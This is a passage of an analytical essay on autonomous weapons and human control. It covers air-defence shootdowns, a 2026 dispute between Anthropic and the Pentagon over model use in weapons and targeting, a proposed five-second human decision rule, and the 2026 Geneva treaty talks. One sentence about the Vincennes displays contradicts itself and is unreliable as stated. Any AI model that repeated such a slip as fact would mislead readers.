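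Work never says outright that existing law and practice are enough. He proposes seven new principles because he finds the Pentagon's policy too general. One would require whoever authorises an attack to know enough about the weapon's performance, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians nearby. A captain who fired a TASM into unknown shipping on an hour-old report could not have met that requirement. But the principles would be American policy, so a later administration could drop them.

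The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. The same law applied to mines and blinding lasers, and governments still agreed on specific rules for both. A weapon may therefore need its own rules even when general law already covers it.

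### The argument from erosion

Bode and Watts draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same weapons. They start from "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In their view, an operator has such control only if he understands how the system picks its targets, knows what is happening around it, and can question its choices and stop the attack. They argue that many air defences leave operators unable to do these things, that decades of use have made this seem acceptable, and that the resulting norm will undercut any new rule about human control.

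Their evidence on the operator's role comes partly from a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have used. Several short-range systems reportedly need only about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. At that speed, they say, operators who are required to approve an attack get only a brief chance to veto it. They also examine five shootdowns: Iran Air Flight 655, the two Patriot cases of 2003, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

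The catalogue is less reliable than its numbers make it look. Much of it comes from manufacturers and the trade press, and Bode and Watts describe the entries as indicative. Even if a system can fire within six seconds, its crew may never let it. Some of the shootings are also poor examples of automation. A person decided to fire on Flight 655, and Bode and Watts think the crew that shot down Flight 752 was probably operating in manual mode. They also write that the displays on the *Vincennes* correctly showed Flight 655 descending, but the displays showed it climbing. The cases establish that operators often lacked the time or information to judge a target well, but they are weaker evidence that automation was the cause.

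The claim about norms is harder to test because Bode and Watts think officials follow this norm without ever stating it. The best support for the claim may be a British minister's answer in the House of Lords in 2014, when he said that a human authorises every release of weapons, including those by Phalanx. In automatic mode, however, Phalanx fires at whatever passes its tests. The minister's statement fits that mode only if switching the gun on counts as authorising everything it then shoots at, which is a very weak form of control.

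Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that wants a treaty, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, appeared to remain under meaningful human control. It reasoned that they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings and shoot at munitions, not people, and that a human can override them.

The usual reply to Bode and Watts is that defence against missiles is a special case. Not all of the campaign's reasons for this are convincing. An override is of little use if the operator has six seconds to use it, and a Phalanx and two Patriot batteries have between them shot down three friendly aircraft with people aboard. A better reason is that a ship under missile attack often has no slower alternative. This does not justify most offensive weapons, because their operators can usually let a doubtful target go.

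If the reply is right, the limited human control accepted for split-second defence should not have spread to other weapons, and it is unclear whether it has. After the 2003 shootings, the US Air Force tightened control by taking the decision to fire out of the hands of Patriot crews. But Bode and Watts, in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, ask whether the use since the 1980s of weapons that wait in the air for a target has also changed what people accept as human control. These weapons mostly attack things on the ground, so the need for split-second defence can't justify them. Still, finding little human control in both kinds of weapon would not show that one made the other acceptable. Better evidence would be officials citing Phalanx as their reason for approving an offensive weapon.

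### The argument from restraint

Work presents LOCAAS as proof that the United States will give up a promising weapon when it is too risky to use. Adding the TASM makes this an argument that should appeal to supporters of a treaty. The Pentagon had two weapons that could search for targets unsupervised, abandoned both because they might attack the wrong thing, and managed without them, so other states could do the same.

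The motive is the most doubtful part of the argument from precedent. Fear of attacking the wrong target was at most one of several reasons for giving up the TASM and LOCAAS. The enemy the TASM was built to fight was gone and LOCAAS had become expensive, so abandoning them does not show much restraint.

The TASM's mission also returned once China had built up its navy, but the new missiles have data links, and nobody has revived the old method of flying out without one and searching for whatever was there. Concern about hitting the wrong target seems to have had a more lasting effect on how the US Navy designs such missiles than on whether it wants them. This is only a partial success for restraint, because the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can continue to its target when jamming cuts the link.

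The Army also became less restrained with Patriot when the threat changed, coming to rely on an automatic mode that it had first told crews not to use.

Perimeter may be a better precedent, because the Soviet military apparently rejected a fully automatic version at the height of the Cold War, when it faced a powerful enemy. But the Soviet Union had a selfish reason for caution, since a false launch would have led to its own destruction, whereas a TASM's mistake would mainly have harmed neutral sailors. States are probably most willing to give up autonomy when they would suffer from its errors themselves.

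Work's LOCAAS example also fits poorly with his argument from continuity. If Pentagon leaders dropped it because an unsupervised search was too risky, they did not regard it as just another guided weapon. Work can answer that their caution is part of the practice he is defending. In that case, the safety of new weapons depends on later Pentagon leaders being equally cautious, and ARI notes that the current Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed".

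### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over a contract. According to ARI, the company wanted to keep certain safety limits on the use of its models, and the Pentagon would not agree. In March, Anthropic sued the administration. The subjects in dispute included autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider interviewed Michael Horowitz about the dispute. Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote the 2015 introduction to autonomous weapons, and Horowitz later oversaw the Pentagon office that revised Directive 3000.09. He said that about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and gave Phalanx as an example. He also described a missile that homes in on enemy radars. Nobody supervises it after launch, and it will attack any radar it finds,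 even one on the roof of a school.

Anthropic had objected to "fully autonomous weapons". Horowitz used these precedents to argue that the phrase is too vague, because a ban on such weapons might cover some that most people accept. That is a sound reason to define terms carefully, but it does not answer Anthropic's main objection, which by Horowitz's account was that large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) are not reliable enough to control weapons. Phalanx works by fixed rules, so its history does not show whether language models are reliable enough.

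Horowitz agreed with Anthropic about language models. He added that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been asking for weapons that used them. If so, the two sides disagreed about a possible future request, and the old weapons could not have settled that disagreement. Horowitz, who helped write the policy he was defending, expected the Pentagon to follow its own rules. Schneider was less sure, and asked what those rules were worth if senior officials ignored the law. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons.

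Horowitz also said that the amount of autonomy already in service makes it harder to discuss what AI should not do. This is close to what Bode and Watts would predict, because accepting an old weapon has made it harder to object to a new one. But one remark in an interview is weak evidence of a norm, and Horowitz insisted throughout that a human must remain legally responsible for every use of force.

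The interview also dealt with where the software runs. An autonomous weapon usually has to work without a link to its controllers, so it cannot depend on a model in a distant data centre. A company that offers its models only from data centres would therefore keep them out of most autonomous weapons, but not out of targeting. ARI cites press reports that the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's model, within Maven during the 2026 war with Iran, as part of a process that produced targets for people to consider. Horowitz worries more about this kind of use, in which senior commanders may trust a computer's recommendations too readily. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado is a closer precedent than Phalanx, because the crew approved an attack with little information beyond what the computer gave them.

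### A five-second rule

ARI wants Congress to pass a law requiring a human decision window of at least five seconds before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond faster would be exempt. ARI wants human approval to be the norm and autonomy to be an exception that someone has to justify. It quotes Scharre's view that for many uses a person could still authorise targets "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay".

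The five-second figure comes partly from a laboratory study of how quickly people in automated cars take in the traffic around them. According to ARI's summary, people understand very little in under three seconds and gain little more after about seven. But a driver sees the road directly, while a Patriot operator sees a symbol that the computer has already labelled. The operator may need information that isn't on the screen, and five seconds is too short to get it by telephoning headquarters.

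ARI supports the rule with the Patriot shootings, which fit it poorly. It says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, but the British Ministry of Defence put the time at about one minute. If the British figure is right, the crew had twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired. The rule would have helped more in the F/A-18 case. The officer did not intend to fire, so a system that needed his approval would probably not have launched. But Patriot was set to engage ballistic missiles at the time, so ARI's exemption for urgent defence would presumably have covered it.

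Phalanx would also need the exemption, because the window would use up all the time the gun has to fire. The rule would therefore exempt most of the weapons whose accidents ARI cites and apply mainly to weapons that search for targets to attack.

The rule's effect on those weapons depends largely on when the five seconds begin. If they begin before launch, the captain of a ship armed with TASMs could comply by waiting five seconds before pressing the button, and the missile would search exactly as before. The rule would change much only if they begin once the weapon has found a target. The weapon would then need a data link, and a missile without one would be illegal unless a commander waived the rule. It also matters whether the operator has to approve the attack, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, or merely has a chance to stop it. ARI seems to intend approval, because it wants people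 in the loop, but it also writes of preserving "some possibility of intervention", which could mean only a veto.

Work had already objected to such rules in 2021. The CBU-105 releases 40 submunitions that strike within seconds, so he calculated that supervising each one would take 40 operators. He feared that commanders would turn to unguided weapons instead and kill more civilians. His example is a good argument against requiring approval for every submunition when a person has already chosen the group of vehicles. It is less persuasive for a weapon like LOCAAS, which could wait for an answer. But if 16 LOCAAS reported targets at once to a single operator who spent five seconds on each, the last would wait 80 seconds for an answer.

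ARI's other proposal fits the history better. It would require the maker of an AI system to document the system's training data, known faults and unsuitable uses before the Pentagon bought it. Patriot's operators might have learned from such a document that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles, which its testers already knew before 2003, but the document would not have corrected the fault.

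### The talks in Geneva

Older weapons complicate United Nations talks on what a treaty should cover. The "working characterization" that government experts agreed on in September 2026 is based on what a weapon can do, so a future agreement could cover some air defences and homing missiles that many countries already own. Those countries therefore have a reason to resist strict rules or insist on exemptions.

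The experts' report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. All 128 parties have to agree, so any one could block the plan. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

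The delegates reached a compromise after four in the morning on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an international instrument and will recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed out that only a month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations.

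Both reactions are reasonable. After more than ten years of discussion, the parties have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but any one of them can still prevent it from becoming law. The wording gives the opponents of a treaty two more years without committing them to anything.

The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on all others. Most of the older weapons would probably be restricted rather than banned. CAPTOR, for instance, was limited to one place and one kind of target. The TASM would be harder to classify, because its effects were fairly predictable in an empty sea but very unpredictable in a shipping lane. Since the same missile could be used in either place, a rule would also have to limit where and how crews could use it.

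The talks also suggest that a country under threat may accept limits on some autonomous weapons. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Ukraine is at war, and Horowitz notes that some of its drones can already finish an attack by themselves if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. However, Ukraine had little to lose by taking this position while Russia was blocking the agreement.

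InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to be ready to negotiate outside the convention, where one country could not stop them. Governments did this with anti-personnel land mines. Dissatisfied with the convention's rules, they agreed a separate ban in 1997 and persuaded most of the world to join. The United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the ban because of the threat from Russia.
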